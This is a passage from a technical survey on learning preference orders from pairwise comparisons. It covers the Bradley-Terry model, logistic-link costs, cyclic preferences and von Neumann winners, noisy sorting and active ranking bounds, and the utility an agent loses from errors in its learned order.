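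This method fails if the tutor errs, because one wrong answer can contradict the others and leave no grade values that fit them all. For an unreliable tutor, Weng and colleagues use a Bradley-Terry model with a precision parameter c. At c = 0 the tutor guesses, and as c grows the answers approach those of an error-free tutor. The agent chooses the grade values under which the answers it has received are most probable.

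To estimate its uncertainty, the agent resamples these answers with replacement many times and refits the values each time, which gives a range for every grade. To compare two runs, it uses these ranges to calculate the lowest and highest probability that the first is better. It asks the tutor only if 1/2 lies between them.

Weng and colleagues tested the method on random decision processes with five actions in each state. With 100 states, the agent referred between 8 and 20 per cent of its comparisons to the tutor, and the share increased with the number of grades, which ranged from 5 to 25. Its estimated value was on average less than 1 per cent below that of an agent that always asked. But each run had 100,000 steps, and the algorithm makes at least one comparison per step, so even 8 per cent would be at least 8,000 questions, far more than most people would answer.

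### The price of the logistic link

Frequencies give poor estimates of large differences because the logistic curve is steepest at a difference of zero and flattens in both directions. At a difference of z, its slope is p(1 − p), where p = σ(z), and the reciprocal of the slope is 2 + e^z + e^(−z). κ (kappa) is the largest value of this reciprocal over all the differences that might occur.

| Difference in utility | Probability that the better item wins | One over the slope |
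|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 9.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 |

To see how κ affects the number of answers needed, suppose the agent asks the same question n times. The observed frequency has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing this by the slope, p(1 − p), gives the standard error of the estimated difference, 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). To reduce this error to 1, the agent needs about 22,000 answers when the difference is 10, but four when it is zero.

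When the difference between two items is 10, the judge makes a mistake about once in 22,000 answers. A thousand identical answers are strong evidence that the difference is large, but they can't distinguish 10 from 20. A large difference helps if the agent only has to identify the better item, because a single answer is almost always right.

Differences this large arise easily when the judge compares whole trajectories. If each state's utility is between 0 and 1 and β = 1, two ten-step trajectories can differ in utility by as much as 10, and κ grows exponentially with trajectory length. Two single states can differ by at most 1, so κ is about 5.

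Much of the theory of κ comes from logistic bandits, where a learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives a yes-or-no reward, and the probability of a yes is a logistic function of an unknown score. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) defines κ and notes that it can grow exponentially with the range of possible parameters. Earlier proofs used the logistic function's smallest slope as a bound everywhere, which treats every answer as if it were as uninformative as the worst one. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) gives two algorithms with better regret bounds. If d is the number of features that describe an action and T is the number of rounds, the first algorithm's regret grows at most as √κ·d·√T·log T, and the second's as d·√T·log T + κ·d²·(log T)².

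In the second bound, κ multiplies only the term that grows more slowly with T. This is an improvement in the long run, but the κ term can remain the larger one for many rounds. With d = 10 and κ = 22,000, and ignoring constant factors, it is larger until T reaches about 5 × 10¹³ rounds.

*Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) refines the analysis further by separating the slope at the best action from the smallest slope anywhere. This is especially useful for comparisons because, as the agent learns, it can compare good items mainly with other good items, so the differences are small and the curve is steep. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) proves a regret bound whose leading term depends on the slope at the optimum, with κ only in a lower-order term. It concludes that learning from preferences is statistically as efficient as learning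 from direct rewards. That conclusion concerns the leading term, and when comparisons are limited, the term containing a large κ can still dominate the bound.

In reinforcement learning, κ often remains in the leading term. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a regret bound that grows as √(κd³T), up to logarithmic factors, and compares it with Wu and Sun's bound of d³√(κT). It also cites a 2022 bound without κ, which assumes that the probability of a preference rises linearly with the difference in reward.

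The same problem affects the training of language models from human preferences. If one answer is clearly better than another, the Bradley-Terry model implies a very large difference in reward, and earlier bounds on the amount of data needed grow exponentially with the largest possible reward. Researchers had conjectured that this growth might be unavoidable. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) disproves the conjecture with SE-POPO, which it presents as the first algorithm to avoid exponential growth. At least part of the growth therefore came from the earlier algorithms, not from the comparisons themselves.

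### What if the link function is wrong?

The agent can draw some conclusions without knowing the exact link F. If F is strictly increasing, the better state wins more than half the time, so the majority answers give the order. The agent can also tell which of two gaps is larger, because the better state wins more often when the gap is larger. This is enough to choose between B and an even gamble between A and C. The gamble is better exactly when the gap between A and B exceeds the gap between B and C, so the agent should gamble if the judge prefers A to B more often than B to C.

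For other gambles, the agent needs the ratio of the gaps, which does depend on the link. The table below compares the logistic link with the normal cumulative distribution function and a straight line. In every case the judge prefers A to B 60 per cent of the time, and utilities are scaled so that u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0.

| Link | u(B) if B beats C 80% of the time | Predicted rate at which A then beats C | u(B) if B beats C 99% of the time |
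|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.77 | 86% | 0.92 |
| Normal | 0.77 | 86% | 0.90 |
| Linear | 0.75 | 90% | Impossible |

The three links give similar utilities when the frequencies are moderate. The utilities diverge when one frequency is close to 100 per cent, where the estimate depends most on the shape of the curve. A gamble that gives A with probability 0.91 and C otherwise is worse than B under the logistic link but better under the normal one. The linear link can't fit the last column, since A would have to beat C more than 100 per cent of the time.

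The third pair also tests the Bradley-Terry model, under which the log-odds for A against C must equal the sum of the log-odds for A against B and for B against C. If a judge errs one time in ten on every pair, the model predicts from the first two pairs that A should beat C almost 99 per cent of the time, but the observed rate is 90 per cent. However, the logistic and normal links make almost the same prediction in the table, so an agent may need a lot of data to distinguish them.

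When the model is badly wrong, even the sign of a fitted difference can mislead. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four answers, a, b, c and d. The log-odds favour {a, b} over {c, d} on average, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards give {a, b} a lower average reward than {c, d}. The preferences include a cycle: b beats d 98 per cent of the time, d beats c 94 per cent of the time and c beats b 64 per cent of the time, so no set of utilities can produce these majorities under any increasing link.

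*Sign-SZPO* (2025) warns that assuming the wrong model could cause significant loss in real tasks, and develops a method with guarantees when the link function between utilities and answers is unknown. The method still assumes that such utilities exist, however, and no utilities can represent a cycle of preferences.

### When the comparisons form a cycle

A cycle can arise by accident even if the judge has a fixed order. Suppose the true order is A ≻ B ≻ C and the judge errs one time in ten on each pair. If the agent asks about each pair once, the answers form a cycle 9 per cent of the time. Repeating the questions removes such cycles.

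Other cycles are part of the preferences themselves. Colaço Carr and colleagues give the example of a judge who compares a robot's behaviour on position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever option is better on two of the three. If A scores (3, 1, 2) on these features, B scores (2, 3, 1) and C scores (1, 2, 3), then A beats B on position and stability, B beats C on position and speed, and C beats A on speed and stability. Pooling the answers of several people can also produce a cycle.

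One way to handle contradictory comparisons is to look for the order that violates the fewest of them. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB each violate one comparison. Each puts a different item first, so the criterion doesn't help the agent choose the best item.

With more items, finding such an order is also hard. Twenty states can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. Cohen, Schapire and Singer (1999), in *Learning to Order Things*, prove that finding the order that agrees best with a set of weighted preferences is NP-complete, so the problem has no known efficient algorithm. It is NP-complete even if the preferences are a weighted combination of simple rankings that sort the items into only three levels. An approximate solution is easier to find. For any order, either it or its reverse agrees with at least half of the comparisons, and Cohen and colleagues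 describe fast greedy algorithms that guarantee a good approximation.

### The von Neumann winner

Another response is to give up on finding an order and choose at random in a way that no alternative can beat. This idea comes from dueling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks two items and observes which one wins. Most of this work assumes a Condorcet winner, an item that beats each of the others more than half the time, but a cycle of three has no such item. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) instead proposes the von Neumann winner, a probability distribution over the items. An item drawn from it wins at least half the time, on average, against any fixed opponent.

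The distribution always exists, by von Neumann's minimax theorem for zero-sum games. In the game, two players each pick an item, and the one whose item wins the comparison receives a point from the other. Neither player has an advantage, so each has a random strategy that does not lose on average.

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all with the same probability, the von Neumann winner gives each item a weight of 1/3. Unequal probabilities change the weights. Suppose A beats B 90 per cent of the time, B beats C 70 per cent and C beats A 60 per cent. The margins, defined as the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Each item's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A has a weight of 2/7, B 1/7 and C 4/7. An item drawn with these weights has an average margin of zero against each of A, B and C. Against A, for example, B loses by 0.8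 and C wins by 0.2, so the average is (1/7)(−0.8) + (4/7)(0.2) = 0.

The same calculation applies to the policies P, Q and R discussed earlier, which formed a cycle although the judge had a fixed order over states and never made a mistake. The von Neumann winner uses P with probability 0.26, Q with probability 0.21 and R with probability 0.53. None of the three policies beats this mixture more than half the time. But the rule depends only on how often each policy beats the others, so it can give a high probability to a policy with a low expected utility.

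An agent can learn a von Neumann winner from noisy comparisons. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes an algorithm by Balsubramani and colleagues that discards items once it is confident that they can't be part of the winner. If the winner is unique and includes s items, the leading term of the regret grows as √(sT), so a large number of clearly inferior items adds little regret in the long run.

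### Markov decision contests

Finding a von Neumann winner by enumerating policies is impractical in a large environment. With 100 states and five actions, there are about 8 × 10⁶⁹ policies that choose one fixed action in each state. Colaço Carr and colleagues avoid the enumeration with a model called the Markov decision contest.

A contest is a Markov decision process in which a preference margin M replaces the reward. M measures how strongly one state-action pair is preferred to another, and swapping the pairs changes its sign. The agent acts indefinitely, and a policy's occupancy measure is the long-run share of time it spends on each state-action pair. The comparison between two policies is the average of M when the first pair is drawn from the first policy's occupancy measure and the second pair from the other's. A policy is optimal if this average is at least zero against every other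 policy.

If M is the difference between two rewards, the contest is equivalent to an ordinary Markov decision process, but in general M can contain cycles. For their main results, Colaço Carr and colleagues assume that the environment is unichain, which roughly means that the agent settles into a single set of recurring states under any fixed policy. They then prove that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, although it may have to randomise.

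They also show how to find an optimal policy by solving a linear program for the occupancy measure. For 100 states and five actions, the program has 601 variables and 1,101 constraints. Solving it takes time polynomial in the number of state-action pairs, as for an ordinary Markov decision process.

For larger problems they propose Hedged Policy Iteration, which begins by choosing all actions with equal probability and then repeats three steps:

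1. It computes the occupancy measure of the current policy and adds it to a running average.
2. It scores each action by the expected long-run margin of taking it and then following the current policy, compared with the current policy's usual behaviour.
3. It multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential function of its score and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

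The policies from individual rounds may never converge. In a cycle of three states, if one policy mostly reaches A, the next tends to move towards C, which beats A, and then the one after that towards B, which beats C. The algorithm therefore returns a policy whose occupancy measure equals the running average of the occupancy measures from the individual rounds.

The optimality gap of a policy is the largest average margin that any opponent can achieve against it. After K rounds, the gap of the returned policy is at most

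4·M_max·τ·√(log|A| / K),

where M_max is the largest possible margin, |A| is the number of actions and τ measures how slowly policies approach their long-run behaviour. The theorem also requires the environment to be aperiodic, which rules out behaviour that alternates forever in a fixed rhythm. Because the bound falls as 1/√K, halving it takes four times as many rounds. With M_max = 1/2, τ = 10 and five actions, it guarantees a gap of 0.05 only after about 260,000 rounds. The number of states does not appear in the formula, but a larger environment may have a larger τ.

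The algorithm computes these rounds without querying the judge. The theorem assumes that the algorithm knows the margin and the dynamics, so the theorem does not bound the number of comparisons or the amount of exploration.

If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, using the probability of winning as the margin can favour a different policy from the one with the highest expected utility. Suppose u(A) = 10, u(B) = 4 and u(C) = 0, and a gamble gives A with probability 0.45 and C otherwise. The gamble's expected utility is 4.5, compared with 4 for B, but it beats B only 46 per cent of the time. Colaço Carr and colleagues recommend fitting the margin M inside the logistic function instead. With ideal data, M then equals the difference in reward, so the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected reward.

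### Thirteen test problems

The experiments used 13 tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with episodes of up to 2,048 steps. Eleven were standard control tasks in which the margin was the difference in ordinary reward. The other two had cyclic preferences. In one, a walker could be high, fast or stable. High beat fast, fast beat stable and stable beat high, so the optimal policy spends a third of its time on each. In the other, the margin favoured a robot arm that stretched outwards and stayed ahead of its rival in a counter-clockwise direction. Under the optimal policy, the arm's fingertip traces a circle.

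Colaço Carr and colleagues compared two neural-network versions of their algorithm, HPI and HPI-Clip, with an earlier method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO). They ran each method ten times per task and measured performance over all of training. On the 11 standard tasks, HPI-Clip was significantly better than SPPO on seven and significantly worse on one, while HPI was better on six and worse on one. Both versions were better than SPPO on the two cyclic tasks.

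One likely reason is that SPPO receives a preference only at the end of an episode and spreads it evenly over all the steps, whereas the new algorithms use a margin for each step. When Colaço Carr and colleagues averaged the feedback over more steps, performance got worse in most environments. The advantage therefore depends on having a judge, or a model of one, that can compare individual steps.

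Another test used preference models learned from data. For each task, the researchers saved 500 trajectories and sampled 100,000 comparisons from them. HPI-Clip again beat SPPO on seven of the standard tasks and lost on one, HPI beat it on eight and lost on one, and both beat it on the cyclic tasks. But the trajectories came from agents trained with the true margin or reward, so the data already covered the states such agents reach. An agent without access to the order would have to find those states itself, and would need a judge to make 100,000 comparisons.

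## How many comparisons does it take to learn the order?

Suppose first that the agent can ask the judge to compare any two states, and that the judge never errs. Finding the hidden order is then the same problem as sorting a list, so sorting theory gives the number of comparisons needed almost exactly.

### Sorting with a reliable judge

There are n! possible orders of n states. Each comparison has two possible answers, so k comparisons can produce at most 2^k different sequences of answers. If two orders led to the same sequence, the agent could not tell them apart. It therefore needs 2^k ≥ n!, or k ≥ log₂(n!). For 100 states, no strategy can guarantee finding the order with fewer than 525 comparisons.

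Binary insertion comes close to this bound. The agent keeps a sorted list and adds one state at a time. It compares the new state with the one in the middle of the list, then repeats this in the half where the new state belongs. Placing a state in a list of k takes at most log₂(k + 1) comparisons, rounded up, for a total of at most 573 for 100 states.

| States | Lower bound | Binary insertion, at most | All pairs | Best state only |
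|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 25 | 45 | 9 |
| 100 | 525 | 573 | 4,950 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 8,530 | 8,977 | 499,500 | 999 |

The first two columns grow roughly as n log₂ n and the number of pairs as n²/2, so transitivity saves more comparisons as the number of states increases.

Finding only the best of 100 states takes 99 comparisons, because each of the others has to lose at least once and each comparison has one loser. A knock-out tournament achieves this. Finding the second-best state then takes at most six more, because it must have lost directly to the best state, which met at most seven opponents. If the best state is unreachable or hard to reach reliably, the agent needs to know more of the order.

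### Learning from random comparisons

Binary insertion is a form of active learning, since each question depends on the earlier answers. A passive learner works from comparisons it did not choose, such as judgements about randomly drawn pairs.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a passive learner's hypothesis set is a standard measure of how much data the learner needs. Here each hypothesis is a possible order, which predicts an answer for every pair of states. A hypothesis set shatters a collection of pairs if every possible combination of answers to those pairs matches the predictions of some hypothesis in the set. The VC dimension is the size of the largest collection that the set shatters.

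For orders of n items, the VC dimension is n − 1. *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (Ailon, 2011) gives a short proof that it can't be larger. If each item is a dot and each pair is a line between two dots, any n lines between the n dots contain a closed loop. If each item on the loop beats the next one, the answers form a cycle, which no order can produce. But n − 1 pairs that link the items in a chain contain no loop, so every combination of answers to them fits some order.

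A simpler bound comes from counting the hypotheses. Suppose the agent picks any order that agrees with all m random comparisons it has seen. An order that gets more than a share ε of all pairs wrong agrees with m independent comparisons with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are fewer than n! such orders, so the probability that any of them survives is at most n!·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives

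m = (ln n! + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For 100 states and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 7,300 comparisons, although there are only 4,950 pairs. An agent that asked about 4,703 different pairs would be certain to get fewer than 5 per cent of all pairs wrong. The bound drops below the number of pairs at about 170 states. For 1,000 states it is about 118,000, less than a quarter of the pairs. Bounds based on the VC dimension replace ln n!, which grows as n ln n, with a multiple of (n − 1)·ln(1/ε), which is smaller only when n is large.

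The counting bound is loose because it adds up the failure probabilities of all the wrong orders, although the same comparisons tend to rule out orders that differ by only a few swaps. To learn the exact order, the agent needs to compare all 99 pairs of neighbouring states, and these comparisons are also enough. Every other state ranks above both neighbours or below both, so only a direct comparison reveals which of the two is better. About 37,600 random draws, with repeats allowed, contain all 99 pairs with 95 per cent probability. The counting bound, with ε set to one pair in 4,950, gives 1.8 million draws.

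Passive learning is still at a disadvantage, because only 2 per cent of the pairs are neighbours and a passive learner can't choose which pairs to compare. Even if no pair comes up twice, it needs about 4,900 comparisons on average to get the exact order, compared with at most 573 for binary insertion.

### A judge with a constant error rate

Now suppose the judge gives the wrong answer with probability p, independently each time and regardless of the states. *Computing with noisy information*, by Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, proves tight bounds for sorting, searching and selection with such a judge. The simplest remedy is to repeat each question and take the majority answer, which the paper illustrates with the search for a maximum.

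If p = 0.1, for example, a majority of 15 answers is wrong about three times in 100,000. Asking each of the 573 questions in binary insertion 15 times takes 8,595 answers and gives the right order of 100 states with more than 98 per cent probability. With more states, more majorities could be wrong, so each question needs more repeats. The total number of answers grows as n(log n)², as *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) explains, whereas Feige and colleagues' algorithm needs only a multiple of n log n. An algorithm can avoid the extra log n factor because it doesn't have to be sure of every answer before moving on. It can go back if later answers suggest that a state is in the wrong part of the list.

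*Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* determines the constant as well. As n grows, the number of comparisons that is both necessary and sufficient approaches

[1 / I(p) + 1 / ((1 − 2p)·log₂((1 − p)/p))] · n log₂ n,

where I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the information, in bits, that one noisy answer can carry. The factor in brackets is 2.3 for p = 0.1 and 43 for p = 0.4. For 100 states and p = 0.1 the formula gives about 1,500 comparisons, but this is only a rough guide because the result holds in the limit of many states.

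Higher confidence may not require many more comparisons. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (2023) cites an earlier upper bound proportional to n·log(n/δ) and a lower bound in which log(1/δ) is a separate term, not multiplied by n. It closes this gap, up to constant factors, for algorithms that can decide when to stop as the answers come in.

### Errors on close calls

Assuming a constant error rate is optimistic, because under the Bradley-Terry model a judge who compares two nearly equal states is almost guessing. If the better state wins each comparison with probability M, then by Hoeffding's inequality ln(1/δ) / (2(M − 1/2)²) answers are enough for the majority to be right with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, this is about 150 answers if M = 0.6 and about 15,000 if M = 0.51.

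*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) analyses ranking when every pair can have its own unknown error rate. It ranks items by a score τ, the probability that an item beats a randomly chosen other item. The score gives the usual order under the Bradley-Terry model and also gives an order when preferences contain cycles. The algorithm compares each item with random opponents and keeps a confidence interval around its score. Once the interval determines where an item belongs, the algorithm stops requesting comparisons for it.

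To find the k best items, the algorithm needs a number of comparisons proportional to

Σ 1/(τᵢ − τ_{k+1})² over the top k items, plus Σ 1/(τ_k − τᵢ)² over the rest,

up to logarithmic factors. Heckel and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better while the probabilities of winning stay away from 0 and 1. The best passive method needs about n log n / (τ_k − τ_{k+1})², as if every item were as hard to place as the two at the boundary. If neighbouring scores differ by about 1/n, the active method's cost grows as n² and the passive method's as n³.

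For learning the full order, the active method's advantage depends on how uneven the gaps between scores are. With equal gaps, every state is hard to place and both methods need about n³ comparisons. But suppose 100 states have scores 0.005 apart, except for one pair that is only 0.0005 apart. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the passive formula gives 400 million comparisons and the active one 12 million, because the active method uses most of its comparisons on the close pair.

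Heckel and colleagues prove that assuming a Bradley-Terry model or another known link function reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor, again if the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Such assumptions can also cause errors when they are wrong. In simulations with ten items, the researchers replaced a fraction of the Bradley-Terry probabilities with random numbers. Two algorithms that rely on assumptions the model satisfies began to fail often, while the one based on scores remained accurate.

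The score-based method wastes comparisons if the judge is reliable. With error-free answers, it needs about n² log n comparisons to find the best item, whereas Heckel and colleagues note that a sorting-based method needs n log n. The difference is larger for the full order. If there are 100 states and the judge errs one time in ten on every pair, neighbouring scores differ by only 0.008, and the score-based formula gives about 1.5 million comparisons, before constants and logarithms. Majority voting with binary insertion needs 8,595. The number of comparisons needed to learn a hidden order therefore depends mainly on how reliable the judge is when comparing neighbours.

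### States described by features

The sorting bound assumes that all n! orders are possible. If each state has d known features, such as a robot's speed and height, many orders may be impossible. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) treat each state's features as coordinates in d-dimensional space. They assume that the judge prefers states closer to an ideal point, which the agent doesn't know. Their model also covers a utility that is a weighted sum of the features.

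Each comparison then shows which side of the boundary halfway between the two states contains the ideal point. These boundaries divide the space into cells, and each cell corresponds to one order. With one feature, 100 states have 4,950 midpoints, which divide the line into 4,951 intervals, so a binary search finds the order with 13 comparisons. With two features, there are about 12 million possible orders, so the lower bound is 24 comparisons, down from 525 when any order is possible. With n states and d features, the number of orders grows as n^(2d), so the lower bound is about 2d·log₂ n.

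Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm takes the states in random order and compares each new one with those already in the list. It asks a question only if the earlier answers and the features don't already imply the answer. After k states, the cell that contains the ideal point is usually so small that a new boundary crosses it with probability of order d/k². The next state has k possible comparisons, so it requires about d/k questions on average. Adding these up over all the states gives a total proportional to d log n. In simulations with 100 states and up to 100 features, the algorithm never asked more than twice as many questions as the lower bound.

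An agent that asks random questions loses most of this advantage. It can determine the order only if its questions include every boundary of the final cell, and there are at least d of these. With 100 states and two features, it must ask about at least 3,500 of the 4,950 pairs to have an even chance of determining the order. The active algorithm can also need more questions than its average, because some arrangements of the states can require at least n − 1 questions even with two features.

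Features can also help when a person gives the same wrong answer every time a question is repeated, which Jamieson and Nowak call a persistent error. Majority voting then fails, and the agent can't reliably distinguish two orders that differ in a single comparison. Jamieson and Nowak have the agent ask about other states instead. If k lies between i and j in the order, then comparing i with k and k with j gives evidence about the order of i and j. The agent can then learn an approximately correct order from a number of comparisons proportional to d(log n)², with an error that shrinks as n grows.

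They tested the method on human judgements of the similarity of 100 audio signals. The task was to rank the other signals by their similarity to a given one. With two features, the algorithm queried 14.5 per cent of the pairs, and its ranking differed from 31 per cent of the human judgements. Rankings taken from the two-feature map fitted to the full data differed from 23 per cent. So most of the disagreement came from describing the signals with only two features and from inconsistencies in the judgements, rather than from asking too few questions.

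### Settling for an approximate order

An agent learning an exact order uses many of its comparisons on states that are almost equally good. In *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, Heckel, Simchowitz and colleagues (2018) study an agent that has to find the k best of n items but can include up to h wrong ones. Their algorithm separates the k − h clearest winners from the n − k − h clearest losers and assigns the 2h items in between without resolving their order. If neighbouring scores differ by about 1/n, this reduces the number of comparisons from about n² to about n²/h, ignoring logarithmic factors. For example, an agent choosing the best 1,000 of 10,000 states with up to 100 errors (h = 100) would need about 1 million comparisons instead of about 100 million.

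Ailon considers a judge whose mistakes follow no pattern. The judge gives each pair one fixed answer, which may be wrong, and the answers may form cycles. The learner seeks an order that contradicts as few answers as possible. If C is the smallest possible number of contradictions, a passive learner can find an order with at most C + μn² contradictions, using a number of random comparisons proportional to n log n / μ². This guarantee is weak when the judge is nearly consistent. To keep the average state within a constant number of places of its correct position, μ must be of order 1/n, and the bound then exceeds the number of pairs.

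Ailon's active algorithm aims for an order with at most (1 + ε)·C contradictions, so the better the judge, the more accurate the order. It starts with a quicksort, which compares states with randomly chosen pivots and uses about n log n questions. It then divides the list repeatedly:

1. It samples pairs within a block to estimate how many answers contradict the current order.
2. If there are many contradictions, it leaves the block as it is. Even the best order of such a block contradicts many answers, so a small random sample is accurate enough to order it.
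3. Otherwise, it moves single states to places that remove contradictions, splits the block near the middle and continues with each part.

The number of questions needed to find these blocks grows as n(log n)⁵/ε⁶. This is far less than n² for large n, but with ε = 1/2, base-2 logarithms and a constant factor of 1, the bound drops below the number of pairs only at about four billion states. The result shows that an agent can handle arbitrary errors without asking about almost every pair, but the formula doesn't give a useful estimate of how many questions it would need in practice. Finding the best order within the blocks is also still computationally hard.

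### Ordering states that the agent has never compared

Without features, an agent knows nothing about a state's rank until it has compared that state with another. In *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample*, Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues (2024) consider a radiologist who compares pairs of X-ray images by how strongly they show a disease. The clinic will later want to rank new images against the old ones without more comparisons.

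One model treats an item's utility as a weighted sum of its features and assumes Bradley-Terry noise in the comparisons. The agent estimates the weights from the comparisons it has, then uses them to estimate a utility for any item whose features it knows. For example, if it has learned that speed counts twice as much as stability, it can rank a state with speed 3 and stability 1 above a state with speed 2 and stability 2, even if it has visited neither.

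Bergström and colleagues bound the share of pairs that the learned weights put in the wrong order. After T comparisons, the probability that this share exceeds ε is at most about (4dT/εn)(α + β), where α and β shrink exponentially with T. How fast they shrink depends on which comparisons the agent has made. A pair is hardest to order when the judge is nearly indifferent and the earlier comparisons give little information about the features on which the two items differ. An agent that chooses which states to compare next by trying to reduce the uncertainty about all the weights equally therefore wastes comparisons.

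The guarantee assumes that the weighted sum is correct. If two states have the same features but different utilities, no number of comparisons will separate them in this model. Bergström and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid that adds a correction for each item. This corrects the order of items the agent has compared, but for a new item the agent still has only the features.

### Rewards that agree on every pair of trajectories

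Drago and colleagues study the harder goal of learning a compatible reward, which agrees with the judge on every pair of trajectories. Their bounds are for environments with S states, A actions and H steps, where the reward for a state-action pair can differ from step to step.

An agent with an error-free judge must at least order the SA state-action pairs at each step. If it has to choose all its comparisons in advance, it needs at least H·SA(SA − 1)/2 of them in the worst case, because it can't know which state-action pairs will be neighbours in the order. If it can adapt to the answers, the lower bound is the number of comparisons needed to sort SA items H times, which is of order H·SA·log₂(SA). With ten states, four actions and five steps, the two bounds are 3,900 and about 800. Learning a hidden order over the ten states alone, the same at every step, takes only 22 to 25 comparisons.

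These are lower bounds, and the number of comparisons needed may be higher, because an order doesn't determine how sums of rewards compare. The assumption that rewards add up is also essential. If the judge could value each trajectory in any way, every one of the (SA)^H trajectories would have to appear in at least one question. The same example has about 102 million trajectories, so the agent would need at least 51 million questions.

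Drago and colleagues also prove that leaving out a single necessary question can make the error in the reward as large as the whole range of possible rewards. Without the answer, the agent can't tell which of two trajectories is better, and almost all the reward might lie on one of them. This is consistent with the results on approximate orders, which count wrong pairs or items rather than measuring the largest possible error in the reward. The proof doesn't establish how much such an error would affect the agent's behaviour.

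With Bradley-Terry noise, H(SA − 1) questions would be enough if the judge reported the exact probability of preferring one trajectory to another. In the example, that is 195. The agent could compare the state-action pairs at each step in a chain, convert each probability into a difference in reward, and add up the differences. A real judge gives only one answer at a time, so the agent has to estimate the probabilities from repeated questions. To find every reward to within ε, Drago and colleagues prove an upper bound that grows as

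S⁴A⁴H·ln(1/δ) / (ε²V²),

leaving out logarithmic factors and assuming that the largest reward is at most proportional to SA. V is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the questions in the chain, where p is the probability that the judge prefers the first trajectory. In the example, with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the best possible V of 1/4, the expression is about 60 billion. This shows that the number of questions is polynomial, but it is useless as a budget.

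The dependence on V favours chains in which each state-action pair is next to one with a similar reward, since the logistic curve is steepest where rewards are close. Although comparisons between similar rewards need the most repetition to find the order, they are therefore the most useful for measuring differences in reward. Drago and colleagues suggest that this may be a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model, because a strong preference would be expected to reveal more about what a person wants than a weak one.

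## How much can a mistake in the learned order cost?

How much utility the agent's policy loses depends on which pairs of states it has in the wrong order and how far apart those states are in utility. The bounds on comparisons limit only how many pairs are likely to be wrong.

### Going to the top-ranked state

An agent can put about 99 per cent of pairs of states in the right order and still choose a state in the middle of the true ranking. Suppose only the final state matters, and the agent can reach any of 100 states with certainty, so it goes to the state it ranks first. If it puts the true 50th state first and has the others in the right order, the only wrong pairs are those between this state and the 49 better ones. These are 49 of the 4,950 pairs, or about 1 per cent.

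If the learned order has m wrong pairs, the agent's first choice has a true rank of m + 1 at worst, because the order wrongly places that choice above every state that is truly better. A bound on the number of comparisons needed therefore also limits how bad the agent's choice can be. If the agent has made enough comparisons to have at most 1 per cent of the pairs wrong with probability 0.95, then with the same probability it goes to one of the 50 best states.

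This can happen even if the judge never errs. Suppose the agent has asked about every pair except the 49 that compare the 50th state with the states above it. An order that puts the 50th state first would then agree with all 4,901 answers.

If the 49 errors were instead swaps of neighbours (first and second, third and fourth, and so on), the agent would go to the second-best state, though the average accuracy would be the same. Average accuracy is a weak guarantee here because it weights every pair equally, while the agent acts only on the top of its order, where any badly overrated state will end up. To guarantee that the agent goes to one of the five best states, at most four pairs can be wrong, which is less than 0.1 per cent of all pairs.

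The guarantee is even weaker if the agent can reach only some of the states. Ten reachable states form 45 pairs, so 49 errors are enough to reverse their order and make the agent choose the worst of the ten.

A limit on rank limits the lost utility only if the gaps in utility between neighbouring ranks are bounded. If no gap is larger than g, m errors reduce the agent's utility by at most m·g. For 100 states with utilities evenly spaced from 1 to 0, each gap is 1/99, so the agent loses at most about 0.49 from 49 errors. Without such a bound, the agent can lose almost all the utility from one error, because the best state may have a utility of 1 and all the others a utility close to 0.

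The loss also depends on how the judge's error rate varies with the gap in utility between two states. Suppose the agent asks once which of two states is better and goes to the winner. Its average loss is the gap times the probability of a wrong answer. If the judge errs one time in ten on every pair, the average loss for a gap of 10 is 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the average loss for a gap of z is z/(1 + e^z). This is never more than 0.28, and for a gap of 10 it is less than 0.0005, because the judge errs often when the gap is small but rarely when it is large.

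### From errors in utility to lost value

Most policies visit several states and have random outcomes, so the agent needs to estimate utilities, not just their order. Let û(s) be its estimate of u(s), and suppose every estimate is within α of the true utility. Let V̂(π) be the value of policy π under these estimates. An episode's return is the sum of H utilities, so V̂(π) and V(π) differ by at most Hα.

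Let π* be the truly optimal policy and π̂ the policy that looks best under the estimates. Then:

1. V(π*) ≤ V̂(π*) + Hα, because the estimates can undervalue π* by at most Hα.
2. V̂(π*) ≤ V̂(π̂), because π̂ looks at least as good as every other policy.
3. V̂(π̂) ≤ V(π̂) + Hα, because the estimates can overvalue π̂ by at most Hα.

Together, these give V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2Hα. If the agent's planning method only finds a policy whose value is within some margin of π̂'s under the estimates, the bound increases by that margin.

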